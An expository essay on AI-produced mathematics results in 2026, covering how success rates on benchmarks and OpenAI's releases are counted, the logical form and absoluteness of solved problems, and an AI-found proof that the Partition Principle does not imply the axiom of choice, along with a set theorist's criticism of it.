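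Epoch AI then let Astra try again, often several times per problem and with larger budgets. Astra resolved three more conjectures, including Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". The benchmark run had cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems solved, although some of that money was spent solving the same problems more than once.

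These scores may underestimate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still reach its spending limit before it finishes the Lean version. The unit-distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it used a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library.

### FrontierMath Open Problems

Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath: Open Problems, a test that does not require formal proofs. *About FrontierMath* describes one purpose of the test as providing a "denominator" for AI contributions to mathematics. Mathematicians contribute unsolved problems and estimate how many people have seriously tried each one, with estimates ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. A specially written program must be able to check any solution. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and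 columns in which any two rows agree in exactly 334 places. A program can check all 222,778 pairs of rows.

Deciding who solved a problem is harder. The list grew to 50 problems in July 2026. In August, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with finding the Hadamard matrix, after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude. The day before, Epoch AI had credited people with solving a problem about a symmetry group called M₂₃, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath*, though one of the solvers had said that they could not separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously, and changed the status of several problems. It suggests counting problems with this label as AI solutions when a simple division between people and AI is needed. Under that count,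 relabeling a problem can raise AI's score without any new mathematics.

Epoch AI removed two problems from its list because their checking programs would have missed too many correct solutions. It removed others because solving them would not have been important enough, and one because the smallest counterexample might be too large for the program to check. In June 2026 the site stopped displaying failed attempts by AI.

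### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra, on subjects from sphere packing to cryptography. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection" and says each resolved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. People prepared the papers with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean certificate for each argument. The company said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000.

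The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. Its ten results would mean a success rate of 50% if it tried 20 problems, but 1% if it tried 1,000. The results are strong evidence that the model can solve such problems, but they don't show how often it does.

### The October release

OpenAI gave more information with its next large release, on 6 October, which included the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised statistics on the number of problems attempted and Lean versions of many of the proofs. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) gives the number attempted as about 4,000. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that the model produced 372 results that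 either resolved a problem or made substantial progress on it, almost all with a single AI agent and a single prompt. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the release four days later. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A complete Lean certificate accompanied 42%. The success rate therefore depends on what one counts:

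| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any result in the release | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last two rows overlap by an unknown amount, because partial results can also have certificates. If every certificate belonged to a full solution, 3.9% of the problems tried would be both fully solved and computer-checked. If all of the roughly 138 partial results had certificates, only about 18 certificates would be left for full solutions, or 0.5% of the problems tried.

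By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Removing three results from the 372 would lower the overall rate only from 9.3% to 9.2%. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for new mathematics. A more important uncertainty was whether the formal statements matched the original problems, which nobody had yet confirmed for the whole release.

The results also included 90 (18%) of the "top 500" open problems in a ranking made by AI systems. If that ranking is sound, the model's success was not confined to minor questions.

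### The hundred most-discussed problems

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mentioned them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Ranking problems by mentions prevents anyone from picking them because AI solved them. But the ranking does not record how many attempts failed, and some of the successes, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, included large contributions from people. The 32% figure therefore measures how fast mathematics is changing, not the chance that a given AI system will solve a given problem.

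It is also not directly comparable with Astra's 3% on Bloom's problems. Epoch AI allowed each model $300 and one attempt per problem and required a Lean proof. Companies working on the most-discussed problems could use stronger internal models, try repeatedly and involve their own mathematicians.

djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The October release had a similar share, 78 of 372, or 21%. The rest were mostly proofs of general statements, so the recent record goes well beyond the kind of search for examples that FunSearch carried out.

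A very large list can mislead readers about how many problems AI attempted. 新智元's *全球AI数学大会战！48小时攻破2400道难题，幕后竟是18岁少年* (2026) reports that AI agents solved 2,400 problems in 48 hours on Left to Solve, an open platform with more than 50,000 problems. That is a little under 5% of the platform's problems, but it is the success rate only if the agents tried all of them.

### What failed attempts show

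Most problems on each of these lists remain unsolved. Some could be independent of the axioms, but a failed attempt doesn't show whether no proof exists or one is just hard to find.

The results on Bloom's 68 problems show that a system can easily miss a proof or refutation that exists. Four other models resolved none of the problems, failing 20 times on the five that Astra resolved. Astra itself proved Problem 548 in only one of three attempts.

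One can estimate how much a few failures should change a person's opinion. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain problem is independent. Suppose also that, if it is not independent, each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, unaffected by earlier failures. Three attempts would then all fail with probability (2/3)³, or about 0.30. If the problem is independent, they are certain to fail. After three failures, the chance that it is independent is

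0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.30) ≈ 0.033,

or about 3.3%.

Even this is too generous for most of the list. Astra made 172 failed attempts at 56 of the problems it never solved, or about three for each. If each attempt has a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, three failures raise the chance of independence from 1% to just 1.03%. Nobody knows whether those problems are like Problem 548 or far harder, so the failures are very weak evidence of independence.

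Failures by a much stronger system would be more informative, particularly if it had solved nearly everything else on the list, but they would not prove that any remaining problem was independent.

### Independent problems on the lists

Adamczewski and Bloom note that a conjecture in their test could turn out to be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case no system could solve it. They raise this possibility for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours one needs to paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7, but which of these is correct may be independent of ZFC. A system that proved independence would get no credit, because the test accepts only a proof or a refutation.

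If FrontierMath Erdős included the question behind a theorem that Erdős proved in 1964, a system that found the same theorem would score zero. The question concerns analytic functions, which are functions of a complex number that can be written as a power series near each point. Suppose that, at each point, the functions in a collection take at most as many different values as there are whole numbers. Must the collection be no larger than the set of whole numbers? Erdős showed that the answer is yes if the continuum hypothesis (CH) is false and no if CH is true. This is why ZFC cannot answer the question either way.

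FrontierMath: Open Problems also contains problems that may be impossible to solve in the required form. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that these make up 10–40% of the collection. If a problem asks for an object that does not exist, its nonexistence may well be provable in ZFC, but a program that checks objects cannot accept such a proof. The estimate therefore does not measure how many of the problems are independent of ZFC.

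Willems counts a problem as resolved if somebody has proved, disproved or "otherwise solved" it, and counts problems with any other status as open. A proof of independence would therefore raise the resolved share only if the database classified it as another kind of solution.

The success rates above are mainly evidence of how often AI can prove or disprove statements. The October release included some results about undecidability, but measuring a success rate for independence proofs would require a list of problems chosen for that purpose. None of these lists includes the task of arguing for new axioms, so the success rates cannot show whether AI could settle an independent question.

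## The logical form of the problems solved

A success rate counts every solved problem equally, whether the solution is a single example or a proof about infinitely many cases. The philosophers Dean and Naibo thought this difference marked a limit of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024), they argued that finding proofs is inherently hard for any computing system, and that the AI successes of the time were brute-force searches that could decide only statements of low logical complexity. We can test these claims against the results of 2026.

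### Why finding proofs should be hard

Dean and Naibo treat the search for proofs as one problem with infinitely many instances: given any statement, decide whether it follows from a fixed list of axioms such as ZFC. They argue that finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and that the complexity of this decision problem is a good measure of how hard it is. That complexity is very high, and no computer that people could build and use can decide arbitrary instances of the problem. They conclude that AI will not make finding proofs substantially easier.

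No algorithm decides every instance for ZFC. Some weaker systems have one, but it can be too slow to be practical. An algorithm can decide every statement in Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of whole numbers but no multiplication. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that, for some constant c > 0, any such algorithm needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, once n is large enough. If c were 0.1 and the bound already applied at length 100, some statements of 100 symbols would take more than 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸. Parallel processors do not change this growth, because a chip of fixed size speeds up each case by at most a fixed factor.

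Dean and Naibo themselves objected that a theorem about an infinite family need not apply to the members anyone cares about. For example, mathematicians have long had an especially quick way to test whether a number of the form 2ᵐ − 1 is prime, but the test does not work for numbers in general. The questions mathematicians choose to ask might also be easier than most. Dean and Naibo examined three successes to see whether computers had found such a shortcut.

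### Three searches

In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Steve Winker later proved by hand that they are enough if they imply that "x or y" equals x for some x and y. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found expressions for such an x and y and a 13-line derivation. The successful run took eight days, with 2,612,977 attempts to rewrite an expression.

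The next case concerns whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. If someone colours every whole number red or blue, must some such triple have a single colour? In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek turned this into a question for a program that looks for ways to make a logical formula true. Let x₃ mean "3 is red", and so on. The triple 3, 4, 5 then contributes two conditions:

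(x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅).

The conditions for each triple require at least one red number and at least one blue one, so a colouring avoids single-coloured triples exactly when it meets the conditions for every triple. The program found such a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824 and showed that none exists for those up to 7,825. The proof takes up more than 200 terabytes.

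The last case is FunSearch's work on cap sets, which took about 2.5 million rounds of writing and testing programs. Besides finding the set of 512 points, FunSearch improved a lower bound by showing that the largest cap set in dimension n has at least 2.2194ⁿ points. Although this bound covers every dimension, FunSearch needed to find only one finite object, which a known construction turns into large cap sets in higher dimensions.

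In each case, the program used a general method to generate candidates and test them until one passed, taking far more steps than a person could follow. Each result amounts to a Σ⁰₁ statement, the kind such a search can prove. If the answer to Robbins's question had been no, EQP could have run forever without showing it.

Famous open problems usually have more complicated forms. The Riemann hypothesis is Π⁰₁ and P ≠ NP is Π⁰₂, and finding a single number that passes a check cannot prove either. Dean and Naibo therefore expected AI's influence on mathematics to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". They did not rule out an automated solution to a famous problem, but thought it might be a long way off.

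Dean and Naibo also recognised a way around the restriction. The claim that a statement has a proof is Σ⁰₁ whatever the statement's own form, because a program can check any proposed proof. A system can therefore establish a Π⁰₁ or Π⁰₂ statement by finding a proof instead of a number. They thought this would be very difficult in practice. Solving old problems had typically required analogies, methods from an unrelated field or a new theory, and the automated provers of the time could not reason in those ways.

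### Classifying the results of 2026

Classifying a solved problem is complicated because once a theorem has a proof, it is equivalent to any other theorem, including 1 = 1, as Lipton (2009) pointed out in *arithmetic hierarchy and pnp*. A useful classification has to ignore the solution and rely on what people can show without it, so it can change over time. For example, Turing observed in 1939 that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π⁰₂ statement, and Georg Kreisel improved this to Π⁰₁ in the 1950s.

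Two of the results below need forms more complicated than Π⁰₂. A Π⁰₃ statement has the form "for every k there is an m such that every n passes a mechanical check". A Σ¹₁ statement has the form "some real number has a certain arithmetical property". The raised 1 means that the statement is about real numbers as well as whole numbers. Statements about continuous functions count as statements about real numbers, because such a function's values at fractions determine it completely, and the digits of one real number can encode all those values.

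| Result | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Σ⁰₁ | A counterexample exists for some number of variables and some degree |
| Riemann hypothesis | Π⁰₁ | Lagarias's inequality holds for every n |
| No zeros of zeta with real part above 7/8 | Π⁰₁ | A finite calculation could confirm any such zero |
| VP ≠ VNP | Π⁰₂ | For every k there is an n such that nᵏ operations are too few for a table with n rows |
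| At least n^1.014 unit distances for infinitely many n | Π⁰₂ | For every m there is a larger n with such an arrangement |
| Erdős's bound for primitive sets | Π⁰₃ | For every margin of error there is an x such that all finite primitive sets above x obey the bound |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force | Σ¹₁ | Some real number encodes a suitable force and flow |

Three of these classifications depend on Tarski's method for deciding statements about real and complex numbers. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomials with complex coefficients, so a program cannot list all the possible counterexamples. Lipton notes that restating the conjecture in terms of whole numbers takes a lemma. One suitable lemma is that a polynomial map that never sends two points to the same place has a polynomial inverse, so any counterexample must send two points to the same place. For a fixed number of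 variables and a maximum degree, Tarski's method can decide whether some choice of coefficients gives such a map with a constant, non-zero Jacobian determinant. A program can then check each combination of number of variables and maximum degree in turn.

Chow (2004), in *Re*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, similarly described P ≠ NP as the claim that for every program and every polynomial time limit, there is a case the program gets wrong. VP ≠ VNP has the same structure. For given n and k, there are only finitely many ways to arrange nᵏ additions and multiplications. Each arrangement may use any complex constants, but Tarski's method can decide whether some choice of constants yields the permanent.

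The method also decides whether n points can have a given number of unit distances. The table uses Will Sawin's version of the theorem because OpenAI's original did not specify an exponent, so its statement begins with an extra "some".

By the Navier–Stokes theorem of September 2026, there is a smooth force that makes a fluid initially at rest reach unbounded speeds as time approaches 1, while its energy stays bounded. Checking that an encoded force and flow obey the equations requires only arithmetical statements about their codes, so the theorem is Σ¹₁. The official Millennium problem is slightly more complicated because it requires a force or starting flow for which no smooth solution exists. It therefore has the form "for some real number A, every real number B fails", which logicians call Σ¹₂. If fluids had always stayed smooth, the answer would have been Π¹₂, with "every" first and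 "some" second.

### What failed in the 2024 claim

The results show that AI is not limited to Σ⁰₁ statements. The Jacobian counterexample is the only result in the table with that form, and most results in OpenAI's October release were not counterexamples.

Logical form also had no clear connection to difficulty. The Jacobian conjecture has the simplest form in the table, since a single example refutes it, yet it stood for 87 years. VP ≠ VNP is Π⁰₂ and was open for less than 50 years. The number of years is a crude measure of difficulty, because some problems attract more effort than others. But theory gives no reason to expect Σ⁰₁ questions to be easy, since they include the question of whether any given program halts.

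Dean and Naibo's description of AI as brute-force search is also no longer accurate. The unit-distance proof used algebraic number fields to answer a question about points in the plane, the kind of borrowing between fields that they regarded as the opposite of brute force. The Decoder's *ai keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture one week after OpenAI published the result. The quasi-Riemann paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

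The proof of the Riemann hypothesis began with an analogy. In Alpöge's account, reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. So a person supplied some of the reasoning that Dean and Naibo thought machines lacked, though Claude's decisive idea was not brute force either.

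The amount of computation provides further evidence. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that an average result in the October release took 1 to 20 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. A ten-page proof is several thousand tokens long, so even 20 million would allow only a few thousand complete attempts. FunSearch, by comparison, tested about 2.5 million programs to find one set of points. The Navier–Stokes and quasi-Riemann proofs took far more computing than an average result. Any cycle of proposing and checking proofs could still be called a search, but in that sense a human mathematician who tries one approach after another is also searching.

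Dean and Naibo wrote that they knew of no high-profile open question whose resolution could reasonably be credited to a computer. By August 2026, *Q* (2026), a note by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted three AI-assisted solutions to problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture. AI-assisted solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis followed within three months.

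### The worst case remains as hard as before

None of this affects the theorems behind Dean and Naibo's argument, nor would a system that solved every problem on every published list. No program can tell, for every statement, whether ZFC proves it, and every algorithm for Presburger arithmetic is extremely slow on some short statements.

The argument failed at the step from the whole family of statements to the ones mathematicians study. Many of those were easy enough for AI systems available two years after the paper appeared. Dean and Naibo had called for a theory of "natural case complexity", which would give more weight to statements that mathematicians are likely to formulate or find important, but they knew of no systematic attempt to develop one. Without such a theory, we cannot use the worst-case theorems to identify which of the remaining open problems are out of reach. Like Gödel's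 theorems, they may also apply to human mathematicians, so they give no reason to expect AI to be worse than people at finding proofs.

### What forcing cannot change

The results in the table differ widely in form, but unlike the continuum hypothesis (CH), they all have truth values that forcing cannot change. Logicians call this property absoluteness. A theorem Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1961 implies that every Σ¹₂ or Π¹₂ statement has it. These classes include all simpler forms, including every arithmetical statement, so the theorem covers the whole table and both possible answers to the official Navier–Stokes problem.

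For arithmetical statements this is easy to see, because forcing adds no whole numbers. But it does add real numbers, and a new one might seem able to encode a blowup that did not exist before. The code for such a flow can be built one digit at a time, together with the extra data needed to verify it. The partial constructions form a tree, and a complete blowup solution corresponds to an infinite path through it.

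Suppose the original model has no such path. Then, inside that model, we can label every partial construction with an ordinal so that extending a construction always lowers its label. The labels remain after forcing, so if forcing created an endless path, the labels along it would decrease forever, which ordinals cannot do. Forcing therefore cannot create a blowup solution. It cannot destroy one either, because the larger model keeps all the real numbers of the original. Shoenfield's proof uses a more elaborate tree to handle Σ¹₂ and Π¹₂ statements.

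The theorem also applies to Gödel's constructible sets, so restricting a model to those sets does not change the truth value of any statement in the table. Therefore, neither of the two methods used to prove CH independent could have proved any of these results independent.

Accepting CH as an axiom would not have helped to prove them either. Suppose someone had proved VP ≠ VNP from ZFC and CH together. CH holds among the constructible sets, so VP ≠ VNP would hold there, and by Shoenfield's theorem it would hold among all sets. ZFC alone would therefore prove it. The same is true of the negation of CH, because forcing can make that negation true.

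Shoenfield's theorem does not cover CH, because CH is about arbitrary sets of real numbers. A single real number can encode a continuous function or an infinite list of real numbers, but not every set of real numbers can be encoded this way, since there are more such sets than real numbers. In an earlier message quoted by Avron (2017) in *A question about references*, Scott Aaronson noted that P ≠ NP and the Riemann hypothesis have equivalents in elementary arithmetic, whereas for CH only questions about its provability are arithmetical. Since forcing can change whether CH is true, Shoenfield's theorem implies that ZFC cannot prove CH equivalent to any Σ¹₂ or Π¹₂ statement.

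Shoenfield's theorem does not extend to the next level. The statement "every real number is constructible" is one step more complicated than Σ¹₂, and it is true in Gödel's model but false in Cohen's.

### Other ways to be independent

A statement covered by Shoenfield's theorem can still be independent for a different reason. In August 2004 a contributor to the mailing list reported that a mathematician thought the Clay Institute's prize problems were probably all provable or refutable in ZFC. The contributor suggested that the problems' logical form might support this view. Raatikainen (2004), in *Absoluteness of Clay prize problems*, replied that a Π⁰₁ statement is not guaranteed to be provable or refutable.

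The standard example is the consistency of ZFC, a Π⁰₁ statement that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove. The statement fails in some models of ZFC, but forcing does not turn a model where it holds into one where it fails. The models where it fails contain extra "whole numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and inside the model one of these counts as the code of a proof that 0 = 1.

Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a more natural example in 1977, though for Peano arithmetic (PA) instead of ZFC. It strengthens a theorem by Frank Ramsey. Choose a group size n, a number of colours k and a target m. Then there is an N such that, however someone colours the groups of n numbers from 1 to N with k colours, some set Y has these properties:

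- all groups of n numbers from Y have the same colour;
- Y has at least m members;
- Y has at least as many members as its smallest member.

Paris and Harrington added the last condition. The set {3, 7, 20} satisfies it because it has three members and the smallest is 3, but {4, 7, 20} does not. The resulting statement is Π⁰₂, since for any proposed N a program could in principle check every colouring. ZFC proves it. Paris and Harrington showed that PA does not, because the statement implies the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove.

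No such example for ZFC is as simple as this one. A commenter on Aaronson's *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?* pointed out that ZFC leaves some Π⁰₂ statements undecided even though forcing cannot affect them. The commenter saw no reason to think that P = NP is independent, though logic doesn't exclude it. Chow explained why independence is so hard to rule out in advance. If someone had proved in 2004 that ZFC could either prove or refute the Riemann hypothesis, that result would have nearly solved the problem, because a program that blindly searched for a proof or a refutation would have been certain to finish.

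Friedman (2004), in *Absoluteness of Clay prize problems*, thought it very likely that ZFC could decide every specific conjecture already made in the core areas of mathematics. The successes of 2026 fit that opinion, except that Lean's logic is slightly stronger than ZFC. Friedman also expected mathematicians to formulate many compelling new conjectures, some of them only Π⁰₁, that ZFC could not decide. The evidence at the time came from Boolean relation theory, which Friedman had developed. One small part of it consists of 2⁵¹² statements, including some Π⁰₂ statements that ZFC can neither prove nor refute. None of those was compelling by itself, as Friedman admitted, but they suggested that large cardinal axioms could matter for ordinary mathematics. Friedman concluded that most mathematicians could safely ignore CH, but not large cardinals.

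## Independence and undecidability results found by AI

OpenAI's October release also includes theorems about what the axioms of set theory cannot prove and what no algorithm can do. The most prominent independence result concerns the axiom of choice, and the most prominent undecidability result concerns polynomial equations whose solutions are allowed to be fractions.

### Choice and the Partition Principle

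If six people sit at three tables, two at each, one can pick one person from every table. The axiom of choice guarantees the same for infinite collections, even when there is no rule for picking. Bertrand Russell's example was infinitely many pairs of socks. Nothing distinguishes the two socks in a pair, whereas with shoes the rule could be to take every left shoe.

According to the Partition Principle (PP), a set divided into non-overlapping parts has no more parts than members. More exactly, one can assign a different member of the set to each part, and that member does not have to belong to the part. If persons 1 and 2 sit at the first table, 3 and 4 at the second, and 5 and 6 at the third, then assigning 1, 2 and 3 to the three tables satisfies PP, even though person 2 sits at the first table and person 3 at the second. Under the axiom of choice, one can choose a member from each part,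 such as 1, 3 and 5. Any such selection also satisfies PP because nobody sits at two tables, so the axiom of choice implies PP.

PP is not so obvious for infinite sets. The real numbers can be divided into parts by putting two numbers together whenever their difference is a fraction. Robert Solovay constructed models of ZF in which every set of real numbers has a well-defined length, and in these models PP fails for this division. Suppose we could assign a different real number to each part, as PP requires. For any number c, the set of real numbers whose part is assigned a number below c does not change when shifted by a fraction. In these models, such a set must fill either almost none or almost all of the line. So almost all real numbers have the same assigned number and therefore belong to the same part. But each part has only as many members as there are fractions, which is too few to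 fill almost all of the line.

In such a model, one can divide the line into strictly more parts than it has points. The set theorist Asaf Karagila, in *On the Partition Principle*, finds this as perplexing as the Banach–Tarski paradox. That paradox, which follows from the axiom of choice, is that one can cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size.

### A question as old as the axiom

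Cesare Burali-Forti came close to stating PP in the late nineteenth century, but claimed that a collection of sets never has more members than the union of those sets. Russell noticed that this can fail when the sets overlap. For example, the set {1, 2, 3} has eight subsets, but their union has only three members. Felix Bernstein used PP in 1901, and in 1902 Beppo Levi stated it explicitly to expose a gap in Bernstein's proof.

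Ernst Zermelo formulated the axiom of choice in 1904. According to *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice* (Blass and Kulshreshtha, 2025), he needed it to prove that every set can be well-ordered, meaning that one can arrange its members so that every non-empty subset has a first member. Cantor had proposed this in 1883 as a law of thought. The axiom also implied the partition principle (PP), and Zermelo gave this as one reason to accept the axiom.

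Russell claimed, without proof, that the partition principle (PP) implies the axiom of choice. Karagila described the question of whether it does as the oldest open problem in set theory. If ZF is consistent, it cannot refute Russell's claim, because both principles hold in every model of ZFC. So either ZF proves the claim or the claim is independent of ZF. Proving independence requires a model of ZF in which PP is true and the axiom of choice is false.

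Such a model would have to contain a good deal of choice. David Pincus proved in the 1970s that PP lets one choose from any collection of sets labelled by ordinals. For a list X₀, X₁, X₂, …, the proof uses the finite sequences that choose one member from each of the first n sets, for any n. Grouping these sequences by length gives one group for every whole number, so PP provides an infinite list of different sequences. These might all be short, so Pincus paired longer sequences with ever larger ordinals, which forces the sequences PP provides to include arbitrarily long ones. One can then choose from each Xₙ by using the first sequence long enough to include a member of it.

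### Building a model in which choice fails

Forcing alone cannot make the axiom of choice fail, since it turns a model of ZFC into another model of ZFC. Cohen solved this by keeping only some of the sets in the enlarged model. Set theorists call the result a symmetric extension.

As in Cohen's proof about the continuum hypothesis, the construction adds infinitely many new sets of whole numbers, x₀, x₁, x₂, …. It describes them by conditions, which are finite lists of facts such as "7 is in x₃" and "12 is not in x₅". Every set in the enlarged model has a name in the original model, which describes how to build the set from the new ones. Swapping x₃ and x₅ turns conditions into conditions and names into names. If a condition forces a statement, the swapped condition forces the swapped statement.

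A set is symmetric if, for some finite list of labels, it has a name that stays the same under every relabelling that leaves those labels unchanged. The set x₃ is symmetric because its name stays the same whenever the label 3 is unchanged. The set A = {x₀, x₁, x₂, …} is symmetric because relabelling only reorders its members. The symmetric extension consists of the sets that are symmetric and whose members, members of members, and so on are also symmetric. *Choice principles in countable partition models* (2026) calls these sets hereditarily symmetric. Together they satisfy all the axioms of ZF.

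The set A is infinite, but the symmetric extension contains no infinite sequence of different members of A. Suppose it did contain such a sequence f, with a name that stays the same as long as the labels in a finite list E stay fixed. Since f has infinitely many values, some value f(n) is an xᵢ whose label i is not in E. Some condition p forces "f(n) = xᵢ". If we swap i with another label j that appears in neither E nor p, the name of f stays the same, so the swapped condition forces "f(n) = xⱼ". The two conditions are compatible, because p contains no facts about xⱼ and the swapped condition contains none about xᵢ. A single condition can therefore include both, but it would force f(n) to equal two different sets, which is impossible.

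With the axiom of choice, one could pick members of A one after another and obtain such a sequence, so choice fails in this model. PP also fails. The finite lists of different members of A can be grouped by length, with one group for each whole number, so PP would assign a different list to every whole number. Writing these lists one after another and crossing out repetitions would give an infinite sequence of different members of A, because a finite number of members can form only finitely many such lists.

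Changing what counts as symmetric can preserve more of the axiom of choice. *Vopěnka's Principle without Choice* (2026) describes a version with countable lists of labels instead of finite ones. In that model one can make an infinite sequence of choices, each depending on the last, although the full axiom still fails. In the 1960s, Azriel Lévy and Pincus produced models with choice for every well-ordered collection but not for all collections. So the form of choice that Pincus later derived from PP was already known not to imply the full axiom.

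Making PP hold is much harder than making choice fail. One example is enough to show that choice fails, but PP has to hold for every division of every set in the model. A natural plan is to extend the model repeatedly, adding whichever assignments are missing. New sets come with new divisions, so this has to continue for a very long time without restoring choice. If each added assignment gives every part one of its own members, the final model will satisfy the axiom of choice.

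Earlier attempts did not succeed. In 2020 a paper claimed to separate the two principles using a new foundation for mathematics called Flow, but Karagila described its authors as "back to the drawing board". In *Partition Principle without Choice via Symmetric Iterations and Sheaf-Toposes* (2025), Gilson proposed a construction by repeated symmetric extensions, but withdrew the paper in January 2026.

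### What OpenAI's model proved

*OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists OpenAI's result as "The Partition Principle does not imply Choice". This means that if ZF is consistent, so is ZF with the Partition Principle and the negation of the axiom of choice. The preprint draws on the theory of symmetric extensions and cites one of Karagila's papers as an introduction to them.

The theorem does not show whether the axiom of choice is true. Before October, someone who found PP obvious but doubted the axiom of choice had to worry that PP might imply it. The theorem removes that worry but gives no reason to believe PP or the axiom of choice. Adding strong axioms does not necessarily settle the question either. *Vopěnka's Principle without Choice* shows that the axiom of choice remains independent of ZF plus Vopěnka's principle, a very strong large cardinal axiom (assuming that the combination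 is consistent).

The claim "PP implies choice" is about sets of every size, so Shoenfield's theorem does not rule out changing its truth value by forcing. In this respect it is more like the continuum hypothesis (CH) than the Riemann hypothesis. But the model proved an arithmetical statement, namely that if ZF is consistent, no number codes a ZF proof of the claim.

Set theorists had known for decades what an independence proof would require, and Karagila was already trying to find one, so OpenAI's system did not have to discover that the question called for such a proof. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can construct a difficult model when asked, but weaker evidence that it would recognise independence in a problem that everyone had treated as ordinary.

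OpenAI released Lean code for the result along with the preprint. The release alone does not show that the certificate is complete, because many of the October results lacked a complete one. A complete certificate would have to be about functions inside the constructed model, because Lean's axioms include choice, which makes both PP and the axiom of choice true for Lean's own sets. Using choice in the proof would not make it circular, since Cohen also started from a model with choice to build one without it. The certificate would also not need to assume that ZF is consistent, because Lean's logic is strong enough to prove it.

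### Formal proofs about CH

People had already shown that Lean can check this kind of theorem. *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (Han and van Doorn, 2020) completed the pair's earlier proof that ZFC cannot prove CH by showing that ZFC cannot disprove it either. The independence of CH had been one of the last six theorems left to formalize on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100, which he uses to track the progress of formal mathematics.

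Han and van Doorn first defined formulas, proofs and the ZFC axioms as objects in Lean, so that "ZFC does not prove CH" became a precise statement about them. They then used models with more than two truth values. With two places, a and b, for example, a statement's value could be the set of places where it is true. The four possible values are then neither place, a alone, b alone, and both, which is the highest. "P or not P" has the highest value whatever the value of P. In general, if all the axioms have the highest value, everything provable from them does too. A model in which the axioms have the highest value and CH has the lowest therefore shows that ZFC cannot prove CH.

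In this approach, forcing amounts to choosing the set of possible values, which determines which statements hold. Han and van Doorn used one choice to make CH false and another to make it true. Making CH true required far more set theory than making it false, even though they did not use Gödel's constructible sets.

At the time, Emmanuel Gunther, Miguel Pagano and Pedro Sánchez Terraf were working on forcing in another proof assistant, Isabelle, and a complete Isabelle proof that CH is independent soon followed. In both cases people formalised an argument that set theorists had understood for more than 50 years, whereas OpenAI's model had to find the argument about PP as well.

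### Karagila's objections

Karagila had promised a bottle of whisky for a solution to the Partition Principle (PP) problem, and several people asked whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would now receive it. Two days after the release, Karagila (2026) answered no in *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*.

Karagila's first complaint was that the preprint is unclear and strangely organised. Its terminology is slightly off, and it proves lemmas that an expert would not expect to find in such a paper. Karagila has worked on the axiom of choice for more than 15 years and can usually understand the strategy of a paper on the subject by skimming it, but could not do so here. The references are also odd. At least three are unpublished lecture notes, including Karagila's own, which the preprint cites for a proposition that appears in published papers. Karagila thought a journal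 should reject the paper without sending it to referees.

The other objection was to how OpenAI released its results. Karagila compared publishing hundreds of badly written solutions at once to a denial-of-service attack, because experts would have to drop their own research to check whether the papers were right. OpenAI could have asked a few mathematicians for advice on the writing. It had spoken only of "progress", but journalists and the public heard that the problems were solved.

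OpenAI consulted an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to publish the results, and promised better citations and exposition in future releases. But Quanta Magazine reports that its papers list only "OpenAI" as the author, so a confused reader has no named author to ask.

None of these objections identifies an error. Karagila looked at the preprint only briefly, did not check the "enormous" Lean code, and does not plan to study the paper. No set theorist appears to have published a check or a clearer version since. So for now, the Lean code is the only basis for confidence in the theorem, and mathematicians have learned little about PP from the result.

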